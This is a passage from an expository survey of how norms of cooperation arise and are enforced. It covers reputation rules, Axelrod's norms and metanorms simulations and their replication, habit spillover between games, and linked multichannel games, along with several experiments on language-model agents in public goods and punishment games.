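where $\epsilon$ is the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help, $\mu_e$ the chance that an intended donation fails, and $\mu$ the chance that an agent receives the wrong reputation. If all three are 5%, the benefit must be at least 1.23 times the cost.

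*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents that learn. In a limiting case, they can sustain each of the eight strategies if their discount factor exceeds $c/b$. The grim-trigger formula gives the same threshold for two agents who keep exchanging donations, because then $T = b$, $R = b-c$ and $P = 0$. In simulations, agents that began by always defecting could also learn each of the eight strategies, even though universal defection is stable under every assessment rule because a good reputation brings no benefit when nobody helps anyone.

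Rules for groups leave even more room for variation. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds 128 assessment rules that sustain high cooperation when each agent has two co-players, and sums them up as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Each rule contains twelve judgements. Five are the same in all 128 rules, and the other seven can each be good or bad.

All these results assume that everyone agrees on who is good. When agents rely on their own noisy observations, they come to disagree about one another, and a refusal that looks justified to one observer looks like cheating to another. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* reports that a population using the leading eight can then split into subgroups that hardly cooperate with each other. It proposes graded reputations instead of a plain good or bad. Agents can also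 share what they know. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tells language-model agents to maximize only their own discounted reward, and gives them a public log of messages about earlier donations to help them judge their current partner.

### Axelrod's norms game

An agent in the donation game loses nothing by refusing to help a cheat. But in a group that shares a common resource, an agent that stops cooperating also hurts those who behaved well. It needs a sanction that affects only the cheat, and imposing one usually lowers its own payoff.

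Axelrod simulated this problem with 20 agents, each of which gets four opportunities to defect per generation. A defector gains 3 and every other agent loses 1. Each of the others has the same chance, $S$, of seeing the defection. The program draws $S$ at random between 0 and 1 for each opportunity, and the agent knows $S$ when it decides whether to defect. Any agent that sees the defection may punish the defector, in which case the punisher loses 2 and the defector loses 9.

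Each agent has two traits, boldness and vengefulness, each with eight levels from 0 to 1. An agent defects whenever $S$ is lower than its boldness, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. After each generation, agents that scored at least one standard deviation above average leave two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Random mutations then alter about one agent in the population.

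In Axelrod's worked example, an agent finishes a generation with a score of −60. It gained 3 points by defecting once and lost 9 when another agent punished it. It lost another 36 because of other agents' defections and 18 by punishing nine of them. It therefore lost three times as many points by enforcing the norm as the net 6 it lost by breaking it.

After 100 generations, Axelrod's five runs had reached three outcomes. One run had moderate vengefulness and almost no boldness, two had little of either, and two had high boldness and almost no vengefulness. Axelrod averaged the changes from one generation to the next to show that the three outcomes were probably stages of a single process.

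Boldness falls first, because when average vengefulness is one half, an agent that defects with a 25% chance of being seen by each of the others can expect to lose about 21 points to punishment and gain only 3. Vengefulness then declines, because only the punishers lose points by enforcing the norm, while everyone benefits from the good behaviour. This is often called the second-order free-rider problem. Once few agents punish, bold agents score higher again and the norm collapses.

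### Metanorms

Axelrod's remedy was to let agents punish those who fail to punish. If an agent sees a defection and does nothing, each of the 18 agents other than itself and the defector may notice, again with probability $S$, and may give up 2 to take 9 from it. If every agent is fully vengeful, one that lets a defection pass loses $18 \times 9 \times S = 162S$ on average. An agent loses 2 by punishing the defector, so it does better to punish if $S$ is above about 1.2% (ignoring what it would lose by punishing other non-punishers).

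All five runs with metanorms established a norm against defection. Vengefulness rose quickly because agents punished to protect themselves, and boldness fell in response. The norm still collapses if the population doesn't start out vengeful enough.

The result depends on the strong assumption that a single trait governs both kinds of punishment. Otherwise, agents could do better by punishing defectors but never non-punishers. Once enough of them did so, agents would no longer benefit from punishing defectors either. Axelrod acknowledged this and guessed that people who are angry at defectors also tend to be angry at those who don't punish them. A programmer could build this link into software agents, but in a society with many programmers, each would have a reason to leave it out of their own agents.

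Reputation can also give agents a reason to punish. Glynatsi and colleagues extend the donation game by letting a donor give up $\alpha$ to reduce a recipient's payoff by $\beta$. If good donors punish bad recipients, and bad donors can regain a good reputation by helping good recipients, the value of a good reputation rises from $b$ to $b+\beta$. Punishing is then worthwhile only if $b+\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$, and if society judges donors who punish as good and donors who merely refuse to help as bad. This is also a metanorm, but agents enforce it through reputation, and it still requires everyone to use the same assessment rule.

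Metanorms also strengthen whichever norm a society has, including an unequal one. Axelrod simulated a group of 20 agents and a weaker group of 10 whose members suffered more when punished. Without metanorms, the stronger group benefited little from its advantages because its members left enforcement to one another. With metanorms, the stronger group could keep the weaker group from defecting more easily than the weaker group could restrain the stronger one.

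### The replication

Five runs of 100 generations are very few, but computing power was scarce in 1986. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both models and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Without metanorms, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded. With metanorms, nearly every run had established the norm after 100 generations, but over the long term it usually collapsed.

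The norm's success makes it vulnerable. When everyone is fully vengeful, defecting raises an agent's score only if the chance of being seen is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. The few defections that remain are therefore very hard to see, and so is a failure to punish them. At a 1% chance of being seen, letting a defection pass lowers an agent's score by 1.62 on average, while punishing it lowers the score by 2. Forgiving agents thus score slightly higher, vengefulness falls, and letting defections pass becomes even safer. Often nobody defects for a while. Vengefulness then has no effect on scores and can drift down by chance. The same slow erosion also threatens other cooperative codes.

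*Axelrod's metanorms models* explains that the share of time the system spends in each state in the long run doesn't depend on Axelrod's starting conditions, because mutation can turn any population into any other in a single step. Without mutation, the starting conditions would matter, because a population in which everyone had the same strategy could never change.

Galan and Izquierdo also varied Axelrod's assumptions:

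- With a tenth of the mutation rate, the norm collapsed much sooner, because vengefulness had longer to drift between mutations.
- With the cost of punishing non-punishers and the penalty they suffer both cut to a tenth, it collapsed quickly. They considered these numbers more realistic, since people who grumble at a latecomer rarely grumble as much at colleagues who said nothing. Under Axelrod's numbers, an agent could in principle lose 3,078 points in one round for failing to punish.
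- With the temptation to defect raised from 3 to 10, almost every run kept the norm. Agents defected often enough for non-punishers to be caught, which kept vengefulness high.
- With three other ways of copying successful agents, all as faithful to Axelrod's idea as his own, collapse came sooner.

Later work has been mixed. Another replication found that punishment at both levels was enough to establish the norm, though its results for groups of unequal power were more complicated. Other modellers objected that Axelrod's agents can copy strategies that ought to be private and know too much about who has broken a rule or punished someone. Agents in an online market would have neither kind of information. Some of these modellers had agents adapt to their own circumstances instead of copying others. Metanorms can clearly start a norm, but whether they can sustain it depends on details that Axelrod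 had no particular reason to choose.

### Punishment among language-model agents

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, had seven GPT-4 agents play a version of Axelrod's norms game. Each prompt stated the agent's boldness and vengefulness, for example "5 out of 7". Agents chose between taking a test, worth about 50 points, and cheating for about 30 more. They then discussed the results, and any speaker could give up 20 points to deduct 90 from another agent. Everyone learned who had cheated. Unlike defectors in Axelrod's game, cheaters did not reduce anyone else's score.

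Groups high in both traits punished most, but their behaviour varied widely across ten games. In some games nobody punished anyone. In two games, after an honest agent punished a cheat, another cheat retaliated. In two others nearly everyone cheated, and the others punished agents who punished cheating because they thought those agents were disrupting order.

The abstract describes the result as a metanorm for punishing those who do not punish cheating, but in the last case the agents did nearly the opposite and enforced a norm that protected cheats. This case does show that agents can punish others for punishing without being told to, and the folk theorem gives no reason to expect such a rule to favour honesty. The study can't show how often either kind of metanorm would arise unprompted, because it included so few games and its prompts told the agents how vengeful to be.

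Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) tested Boyd and Richerson's model in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, presented at COINE, a workshop on norms and institutions among agents. Eight Llama 3 70B agents played diners in two groups of four. Each group split its bill, so each agent had an incentive to order the expensive meal. The prompts assigned four strategies. Easy-going cooperators ordered the cheap meal and never punished anyone. Cooperator-punishers also ordered the cheap meal, but punished defectors. Moralists punished both defectors and non-punishers. Reluctant cooperators defected until someone punished them.

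After each meal, an agent compared its score $\pi_A$ with the score $\pi_B$ of a randomly chosen agent and copied that agent's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_B-\pi_A)}}.$$

An agent two points behind would switch 88% of the time, and an agent two points ahead would switch 12% of the time. The experiment covered two starting mixtures and three costs of punishment, with one run of ten meals for each combination.

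| Cost to the punished agent : cost to the punisher | Start with 2 reluctant cooperators | Start with 3 reluctant cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | Reluctant cooperators take over | Reluctant cooperators take over |
| 3 : 1 | Punishers and moralists coexist | Moralists take over |
| 6 : 1 | Moralists take over | Punishers and moralists coexist |

The agents cooperated when the prompts stated the costs and defected when the prompts left them out. Without stated costs, the model had to choose them itself, and Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suggest that it chose penalties too weak to deter anyone. Once nobody defects, moralists and punishers earn the same, so which of them prevails is largely chance, and a single run of each condition can't separate chance from an effect of the costs. Because the agents followed their assigned strategies without error, the study tests which of four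 ready-made strategies spreads by imitation and provides little evidence about whether language models would invent punishment. Such agents have failed to propose punishment when voting on their own rules.

Models also differ in how they use punishment. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), the better-performing half of each generation passed its strategies on to new agents. Cooperation grew reliably among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents but not among Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents. Adding costly punishment affected the three models differently.

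Other experiments use a public goods game, in which agents pay tokens into a pool that the game multiplies and divides equally among them. If four agents share a pool that doubles, an agent that pays in one token gets back only half a token, while the group as a whole gets two. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents choose each round between an institution whose members can pay to reward or punish one another and an institution without sanctions. Agents that join the first can still leave others to pay for enforcement, so the second-order free-rider problem remains. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to free-ride in this experiment.

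*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives the clearest negative result. Costly sanctions, which sustain contributions in the human version of the experiment, did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. Agents did not retaliate either. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next stayed between −0.13 and +0.12. The largest model mentioned, with 32 billion parameters, did tend to punish low contributors, but this doesn't help if they don't change their behaviour. Every theoretical model from grim trigger to metanorms assumes that agents respond to the penalty for a violation, either by anticipating it or by copying those who avoid it. Agents that do neither can keep imposing costly sanctions indefinitely without establishing a norm.

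One way to avoid the free-rider problem is to give a single agent the job of punishing. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) studies corruption in a public goods game where a leader sees every contribution and can fine the other members, but nobody can fine the leader.

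## How does playing one game change conduct in another?

Axelrod's agents and the donors in the reputation models each play only one game. Agents that play several games may not treat each one separately. An agent that has learned to give way in one game may also give way in another, where it would do better to insist. This is behavioural spillover, in which an agent carries a habit from one game into another, often with different partners. In deliberate linkage, by contrast, an agent makes its conduct in one game depend on what the other agent did in another.

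Bednar and Page modelled how such habits form in *Can Game(s) Theory Explain Culture?* (2005; final version 2007). They wanted to explain why people in one society behave consistently across situations but differently from people elsewhere, without assuming that people in the two societies want different things.

### One strategy for several games

Each agent in the model is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states (tit for tat needs two). Each state specifies an action, and a transition rule gives the next state after each possible move by the other agent.

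| State | Action | If the other cooperates | If the other is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperate | Stay in 0 | Go to 1 |
| 1 | Be selfish | Go to 0 | Stay in 1 |

Grim trigger is the same except that the agent never leaves state 1.

An agent must use the same states and transitions in all its games, but it can start each game in a different state. For example, a grim-trigger agent can start a Prisoner's Dilemma in state 0, cooperating until its partner is selfish, and start another game in state 1, where it is selfish throughout. But a two-state agent can't play tit for tat in one game and grim trigger in another, because the two strategies require different transitions out of state 1.

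### The fishing example

In Bednar and Page's example, two communities fish from boats that each hold one man and one woman. Landing a coho, a large fish, takes two people, while one person can catch the small skimmers. Someone who fishes for skimmers can still help land a coho and share it if the other person hooks one. In all three tables, the man's payoff comes first.

| Fishing | Woman tries for coho | Woman catches skimmers |
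|---|---|---|
| **Man tries for coho** | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| **Man catches skimmers** | 6, −2 | 2, 2 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with coho as the cooperative choice. One community also harvests fruit. Bananas are nutritious but hard to gather, mangoes are easy to pick, and the two people share what they bring back.

| Harvesting | Woman gathers bananas | Woman picks mangoes |
|---|---|---|
| **Man gathers bananas** | 2, 2 | −2, 10 |
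| **Man picks mangoes** | 10, −2 | 2, 2 |

In the harvesting game, the best plan is to take turns, which gives each person an average of 4. Tit for tat can solve both games. When fishing, both people start with coho and keep to it. When harvesting, the man starts with bananas and the woman with mangoes, and each then copies the other's last choice, so they swap every day. If the woman picked mangoes two days running before taking her turn with the bananas, she would get 10, 2 and −2, an average of only 3.3.

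The other community picks cherries or berries. The berry patch is too small for two, and the men can pick cherries only with the women's help.

| Picking | Woman picks cherries | Woman picks berries |
|---|---|---|
| **Man picks cherries** | 4, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **Man picks berries** | 6, 2 | 2, 0 |

The man does better choosing berries whatever the woman does. Given that, she does better choosing cherries, the cooperative choice. This outcome has the highest total payoff in the table, but she has to defer to him every day.

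To do so, she needs a state in which she keeps cooperating even though he is selfish. If she used that state for fishing, he could catch skimmers every day and get 6 while she got −2. To prevent this, she needs a second cooperative state, which she leaves as soon as he is selfish, and a selfish state to move to. She therefore needs three states but has only two.

In the simulations, couples in this community chose berries and cherries in the picking game and caught skimmers in the fishing game. Each person therefore got 2 from fishing instead of 4. The fishing game was the same in both communities, and either community could have solved it if it had played only that game.

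### Which combinations need more than two states?

Bednar and Page studied six games. Besides the three above, they used a mirror image of the picking game in which the man defers, and a game they call Self-Interest, in which both players do best when both are selfish. In the sixth, Knife Edge, constant cooperation and taking turns give equal payoffs.

Two-state agents can provably reach the outcome with the highest total payoff in equilibrium in each of the six games played alone. They can do so in 9 of the 15 possible pairs, but in only 5 of the 20 possible sets of three.

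All the failures have the same cause. Fishing, harvesting and Knife Edge require an agent to stop cooperating when its partner is selfish, while the two deference games require one of the agents to keep cooperating. An agent with only two states can't do both, so every set that mixes the two kinds of game fails. Pairing each of the first three games with each deference game gives the six failing pairs. Only five sets of three avoid the mixture. Four are drawn from fishing, harvesting, Knife Edge and Self-Interest, and the fifth combines both deference games with Self-Interest.

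Three states are enough for an agent to play the fishing and picking games together, but playing the harvesting game with both deference games takes four. When its partner is selfish, a cooperating agent must become selfish in the harvesting game but keep cooperating in the game where it defers. When its partner cooperates, a selfish agent must start cooperating in the harvesting game but stay selfish in the game where its partner defers.

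### What the simulated agents learned

An equilibrium may exist without agents finding it, so Bednar and Page also simulated populations whose automata evolved. The agents sat on a circle and each played with five neighbours. When the Prisoner's Dilemma was their only game, all cooperated in 90 of 100 runs. In the six pairs of games that two-state automata can't handle, the agents solved the deference game and were selfish in the other. Bednar and Page suggest that the deference equilibrium is easier to find.

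Habits also carried over in pairs of games where two states were enough. When agents played only Knife Edge, all of them cooperated in about 5% of runs. When they also played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the figure was 35%, and when they also played the harvesting game, they never settled on constant cooperation. The limit on states doesn't explain these differences, because it allows both solutions. The likely reason is that agents who have solved one game need only a single mutation, in their starting state, to use the same automaton in Knife Edge.

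The other game also affected how forgiving the agents were. When agents played only the Prisoner's Dilemma, 61% of strategies were grim trigger and 39% were tit for tat. In runs that reached cooperation, agents that also played Self-Interest always used grim trigger, and agents that also played the harvesting game always used tit for tat. Both strategies produce the same steady cooperation until an agent makes a mistake, so an observer might not notice the difference before then.

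Bednar and Page then gave agents ten games at once. When five were Prisoner's Dilemmas and one was Self-Interest, the agents cooperated in the dilemmas more than 70% of the time in over 70% of runs. When two of the dilemmas were replaced with Self-Interest games and the payoffs of the other three stayed the same, agents cooperated in those three at least half the time in only 3 of 50 runs.

Agents also tended to keep old habits when their games changed. After Bednar and Page replaced some harvesting games with deference games, agents that had learned to take turns in many harvesting games often kept taking turns, whereas agents that started from scratch with the new set learned to defer.

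### People playing two games at once

*Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games* (Bednar, Chen and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same effects in 212 students at the University of Michigan. Some students played one game with one partner, while the others played two different games at the same time, with a different partner in each. Everyone played at least 200 rounds, and from then on each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another.

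The experiment used a Prisoner's Dilemma, a version of Self-Interest, and two games that rewarded taking turns. In Strong Alternation, taking turns averaged 9 points a round, compared with 7 for constant cooperation. In Weak Alternation, taking turns averaged only 7.5. The table shows how often pairs reached the most efficient outcome.

| Game | Efficient outcome | Played alone | Played with another game |
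|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Interest | Both selfish | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both cooperate | 55.7% | 41.0% |
| Strong Alternation | Take turns | 71.1% | 44.9% |
| Weak Alternation | Take turns | 36.1% | 24.4% |

Efficient outcomes fell from 54% to 36% across the last three games combined, a statistically significant drop. Of the three, only Strong Alternation showed a significant drop by itself.

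Divided attention could explain such a fall, and Bednar and colleagues think it partly does. The evidence for spillover is what people did instead. The next table shows outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The cooperation figures for each pairing come from a later presentation, Bednar and Page's *Modeling the Interaction between Culture and Institutional Performance*.

| Other game | Both cooperate | Take turns | Both selfish |
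|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 15% | 18% |
| Self-Interest | 42% | 5% | 46% |
| Strong Alternation | 41% | 21% | 23% |
| Weak Alternation | 40% | 9% | 39% |

Cooperation in the dilemma fell by about the same amount whatever the other game was, but the conduct that replaced it varied with the game. Students were most selfish in the dilemma when it was paired with Self-Interest. That game is very unlikely to have distracted them, since they took an average of 0.62 seconds a round when they played it alone. The evidence for some of these differences is weak because each pairing had only six independent groups. For example, the difference in selfishness between the Self-Interest and Strong Alternation pairings has a p-value of 0.10.

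Playing Strong Alternation as well seems to have reduced cooperation in Weak Alternation, while playing the Prisoner's Dilemma as well didn't increase it. Pairs who played only Weak Alternation cooperated 33% of the time. Pairs who also played the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated in Weak Alternation 31% of the time, and those who also played Strong Alternation did so 11% of the time (p = 0.022 for the difference between 31% and 11%).

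Bednar and colleagues predicted the direction of spillover from entropy, a measure of how varied the outcomes of a game are when people play it alone. If $p_i$ is the share of rounds that end in outcome $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

With four possible outcomes, the entropy $H$ ranges from 0, when every round ends the same way, to 2, when all four outcomes are equally common. It was 0.02 for Self-Interest, 1.68 for both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Strong Alternation, and 1.98 for Weak Alternation. Habits should spread from low-entropy games to high-entropy games, which fits the strong influence of Self-Interest. The measure is crude, though, because perfect turn-taking has an entropy of 1 even though two rounds are enough to predict the third.

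Most other experiments also show people carrying habits from one game to another. Chang (2024), in *Spillover Effects in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had people play one repeated game after another. Those who began with Prisoner's Dilemmas that supported cooperation were more cooperative in later ones where cooperation was hard to sustain, and the effect lasted. Angelovski, Di Cagno and colleagues (2015) seated people in a circle and had each contribute to one public good shared with the left neighbour and another shared with the right. People didn't treat the two games as separate, even though they were independent. However, Bednar and colleagues cite an experiment by Falk, Fischbacher and Gächter that found no spillover between two identical games played with different groups.

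### When carry-over helps cooperation

Spillover made most of the outcomes above worse, but it can also lead to cooperation where it wouldn't otherwise arise. *Spillover modes in multiplex games* (Khoo, Fu and Pauls, 2017) models agents that belong to two networks. In one, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours and use either tit for tat or constant defection. In the other, they play a one-shot dilemma with four agents from anywhere in the population. Repetition can sustain cooperation between neighbours, but nothing sustains it in the one-shot games.

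Khoo and colleagues compared three ways in which habits might cross over:

- An agent copies the strategy that a successful partner uses in the other network.
- An agent adopts its own strategy from the other network because it earned more there.
- An agent briefly confuses the two networks and uses the wrong strategy.

When conditions were moderately favourable to cooperation, a little carry-over raised average cooperation in all three cases, as neighbours' habit of cooperating spread to one-shot meetings. A lot of carry-over reduced it, as defection spread back into the neighbourhoods. More carry-over steadily raised cooperation in very favourable conditions and steadily lowered it in very hostile ones.

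The result could also depend on how many agents cooperated at the start, even with the same amount of carry-over. When agents copied partners across networks 30% of the time, enough initial cooperation between neighbours made carry-over helpful even if almost nobody cooperated in one-shot meetings, but no amount of initial cooperation in one-shot meetings could make it helpful if almost no neighbours cooperated. Someone who wants a cooperative habit to spread would do better to establish it first among agents that meet repeatedly.

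Khoo and colleagues then let agents with the three kinds of carry-over compete. Those that were only briefly confused usually won, because they could still learn to cooperate with neighbours and defect in one-shot meetings, the combination that scored highest. Agents that reused their own strategy from the other network were the most likely to cooperate in both, and usually lost as a result.

### Do language models carry norms between games?

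In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four language models play a ten-round public goods game with punishment. Some groups played other games first, including three-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote strategic lessons, which went into the agents' later prompts.

| Games played beforehand | Average payoff in the final game |
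|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game | 199.0 |
| Two Prisoner's Dilemmas and the short public goods game, in random order | 182.0 |
| The same three games, in order of difficulty | 153.6 |
| The same three games in order, with neutral advice instead of lessons | 251.1 |

Agents that had gone through the full sequence in order earned 27.4% less than agents with no earlier games. One of them gave the earlier dilemmas as its reason for defecting from the first round on. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism". They found it in 62% of the reasoning they examined, but in less than 5% when the agents received only neutral advice, such as to consider their options carefully.

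The lessons therefore caused the damage. This is weaker evidence that the agents formed habits by playing, since another model wrote the lessons and the agents' own weights never changed. Madmoun and Lahlou also point out that their sequence began with games that reward defection, and that starting with coordination games might have had a different effect.

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) found that cooperation in one game mostly didn't carry over to the next. Agents first played repeatedly, some in groups where "anchoring" agents induced cooperation by setting an example, and then played a one-shot game. An agent's underlying model predicted its investment in the last game better than its experience did. Gemini 2.5 stayed generous, for example, while DeepSeek invested much less. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception. It cooperated more in the last game if its earlier choices had been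 public and 20% of its group had been anchoring agents.

Training a model on a game has a larger effect. In *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026) trained 49 small models to make equilibrium choices in one of 15 games and then tested them on the other 14. The pairing of training game and test game explained 77.1% of the variation in how much the training helped or harmed, while the choice of model explained 2.8%. The small effect of model choice is compatible with the previous experiment because Caiata and colleagues compared each trained model with its own untrained version, which removes the differences in default behaviour that set Gemini apart from DeepSeek.

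Some of the strongest transfer was among the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games in which the selfish action is always better. There was no meaningful transfer between any of these and Harmony, where cooperating is always better. The prompts left out the games' names and gave the actions random letters, so the models can't have carried over a word such as "defect". However, they had learned from labelled examples of one-shot play, not from each other.

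More recent agents also carry over cruder habits. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) changed the visible details of a game between episodes but kept the underlying rule. Agents that learned slowly sometimes repeated a choice that had worked before, such as picking the option at a certain position in a menu, even though the menu had changed. The changes slowed Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 less than they slowed Sonnet 5 and the Gemini Flash models.

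None of these experiments let a population of language models settle on its own norm in one game and then play another, which would be the closest test of Bednar and Page's argument.

### Does the argument depend on limited complexity?

Two states is an extremely tight limit for a computer program. A few lines of code can store a separate strategy for each of a thousand games. Agents that did this would never have to give up cooperation in fishing because of what they did when picking fruit, so that part of Bednar and Page's argument depends on the two-state limit.

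They list five features of culture that their model reproduces: each agent is consistent across games, agents in one society resemble each other, societies differ, habits change slowly, and some conduct is inefficient. They state that four of these do not depend on the limit, and the exception is presumably inefficiency. The Knife Edge results support this claim, because agents there reused a strategy that was easy to reach from one they already had.

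Habits can produce inefficiency even without any limit on states. In a later model by Bednar and Page, a society faces new games one at a time. With probability $\gamma$, an agent starts a new game with whatever the society does in the most similar earlier game. Otherwise it starts with the efficient choice. All agents then move to their best replies. In each game, two agents get $16-\theta$ each if both keep to tradition, $\theta$ each if both innovate, and 4 each if they choose differently.

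Let $\theta = 9$, so that innovating together pays 9 and tradition pays 7. If the society kept to tradition in the most similar earlier game and $\gamma = 0.75$, an agent expects

$$0.25 \times 9 + 0.75 \times 4 = 5.25$$

from innovating and

$$0.25 \times 4 + 0.75 \times 7 = 6.25$$

from tradition. Tradition wins, and everyone gets 7 instead of 9. Had the society innovated in the earlier game, it would innovate again. With this value of $\gamma$, the earlier habit decides every game in which $\theta$ is between 6 and 10. If $\gamma$ is below one half, the efficient choice always wins. What matters here is how often agents fall back on an old habit, not how many strategies they can store.

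Software agents can fall back on old habits for several reasons. A language model has to work out which game it is in, and may judge by its resemblance to one it has played before. An agent with a written memory may keep a rule but not the reason for it, as happened with the menu positions. Agents trained together may share a single neural network. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how cooperation collapses when all the agents learn through the same network and act on it, whatever their local situations. Sharing the network among smaller groups of agents is one way to limit the interference.

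*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model of reinforcement learning to argue that more varied training makes a general motive, the pursuit of reward, more likely to replace behaviour specific to each task. If training on many games gave an agent this motive, the agent might bring fewer unsuitable habits to a new game, but it would also have less reason to bring a cooperative one.

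## Can one game be used to enforce good conduct in another?

Agents that play several games with the same partner can use one game to enforce good conduct in another. Suppose two programs send each other files and also lend each other processor time. If one stops sending files, the other can withhold its own files, its processor time or both. This deliberate linkage, unlike a habit that carries over by accident, targets the agent that defected. The agents don't have to negotiate the rules of both games together, because they make the threat by how they play.

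### Multichannel games

*Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* (Donahue, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) models two agents that play several repeated games in parallel. In the main simulation, each of 50 agents plays two donation games with every other agent. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 in either game, and raises the partner's by 5 in the high-benefit game and 3 in the low-benefit game. The games go on indefinitely, and only an agent's average payoff matters.

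Agents react only to their partner's last moves. Without linkage, a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, two for each game, depending on whether the partner cooperated or defected in that game. With linkage, it consists of eight, because the response in each game can depend on what the partner did in both games.

All agents begin by always defecting. They occasionally try a random strategy, and otherwise tend to copy agents that earn more. The table shows average cooperation over 1,000 simulations.

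| | High-benefit game | Low-benefit game |
|---|---|---|
| **Without linkage** | 74.1% | 37.5% |
| **With linkage** | 87.2% | 64.4% |

Agents could have lost some cooperation in the high-benefit game by using it to enforce cooperation in the other, but cooperation rose in both.

Without linkage, cooperative agents used strategies close to generous tit for tat, which always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. With linkage, they evolved what Donahue and colleagues call Linked Tit-for-Tat. An agent using it cooperates reliably in either game only if its partner has just cooperated in both. After a defection in one game, it is less likely to cooperate in either. The agents could instead have used eight probabilities that kept the games separate.

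### Why linked strategies are more stable

An agent that defects once saves the cost of cooperating, but its partner may then cooperate less. Without linkage, let $q$ be the probability that the partner still cooperates in that game. Defecting doesn't pay if

$$b(1-q) \ge c, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q \le 1-\frac{c}{b}.$$

The partner can therefore forgive at most 80% of defections in the high-benefit game and 67% in the low-benefit game.

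With linkage, suppose an agent defects only in the low-benefit game. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that its partner then cooperates in the high-benefit and low-benefit games. The condition becomes

$$5(1-q_1) + 3(1-q_2) \ge 1, \quad\text{or}\quad \tfrac{5}{8}q_1 + \tfrac{3}{8}q_2 \le \tfrac{7}{8}.$$

The partner can now forgive the defection completely in the low-benefit game ($q_2 = 1$) if it cooperates in the high-benefit game with probability at most 0.8. The defector saves 1 but loses a 20% chance of receiving 5, so it gains nothing. The same condition applies if the defection was in the high-benefit game alone. After defections in both games, the defector has saved 2, and the limit falls from $\tfrac{7}{8}$ to $\tfrac{3}{4}$. Donahue and colleagues proved that a strategy is a cooperative equilibrium if it meets these conditions and always cooperates after full cooperation.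 No other strategy, however complex, can then earn more against it.

Linkage gives agents more ways to meet the conditions. Among strategies that always return cooperation, with their other probabilities drawn at random, about 53% meet the conditions without linkage and about 81% with it. Linkage also makes stable cooperative strategies last longer once a population has adopted them. Displacing one took about 1,000 random mutants without linkage and more than 18,000 with it.

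Cooperation in both games was an equilibrium even when the games were not linked, because these agents do not discount the future. Linking the games made that equilibrium easier to reach and harder to disrupt.

Agents that also remember their own last moves evolved a different linked strategy, Cooperate if Coordinated. They cooperate in every game if both agents made the same move as each other in each game last round, and defect in every game otherwise. This strategy can sustain cooperation when the total benefits across the games are at least twice the total costs. The corresponding unlinked strategy, win-stay lose-shift, needs the benefit to be at least twice the cost in each game. If two games have benefits of 4 and 1.5 and each has a cost of 1, win-stay lose-shift fails in the second game, but Cooperate if Coordinated can sustain cooperation in both.

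Linkage helps less in coordination games, where agents can cooperate without any threat. Donahue and colleagues found that linkage slightly reduced cooperation in some of these games. Basak and Sengupta (2024) found a much larger loss in *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks*, where they simulated two linked versions of the Stag Hunt. In the version where defection was the safer choice, linkage cut cooperation from about 77% to 19%.

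### When agents discount the future

If agents discount the future, linking games can make cooperation possible where it otherwise would not be. Economists first studied this in firms that compete in several markets, notably in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990). *Multigame contact and cooperation* (Montez, Laferrière and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that pairs a hard Prisoner's Dilemma with an easy one. In both games, mutual cooperation yields a payoff of 135 and mutual defection 60. Defecting against a cooperator yields 216 in the hard game and 144 in the easy one.

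By the grim-trigger formula, agents can sustain cooperation in the easy game if their discount factor $\delta$ is at least 0.11, but in the hard game it must be at least 0.52. Now suppose that a defection in either game ends cooperation in both. An agent that plans to defect might as well do so in both games at once, so cooperation lasts if

$$\frac{2 \times 135}{1-\delta} \ge 216 + 144 + \frac{\delta\,(2 \times 60)}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta \ge 0.375.$$

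With a discount factor of 0.5, agents can cooperate in both games only if they link them. The penalty in the easy game is much larger than cooperation there requires, and the excess deters defection in the other game.

Linking two identical games doesn't lower the threshold, because the temptation doubles along with the penalty. In *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, Spagnolo (1999) studied an exception, in which each extra unit of profit is worth less to a firm than the one before. Linking identical games then helps, because the second temptation payoff adds less than the first.

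Linking games can also destroy cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.25, cooperating in the easy game alone is worth 180 and defecting is worth 164, so cooperation lasts. If the agents link the two games, cooperating in both is worth 360 and defecting in both is worth 400, so cooperation fails in the easy game too, and agents this impatient do better to keep the games separate.

### What people do

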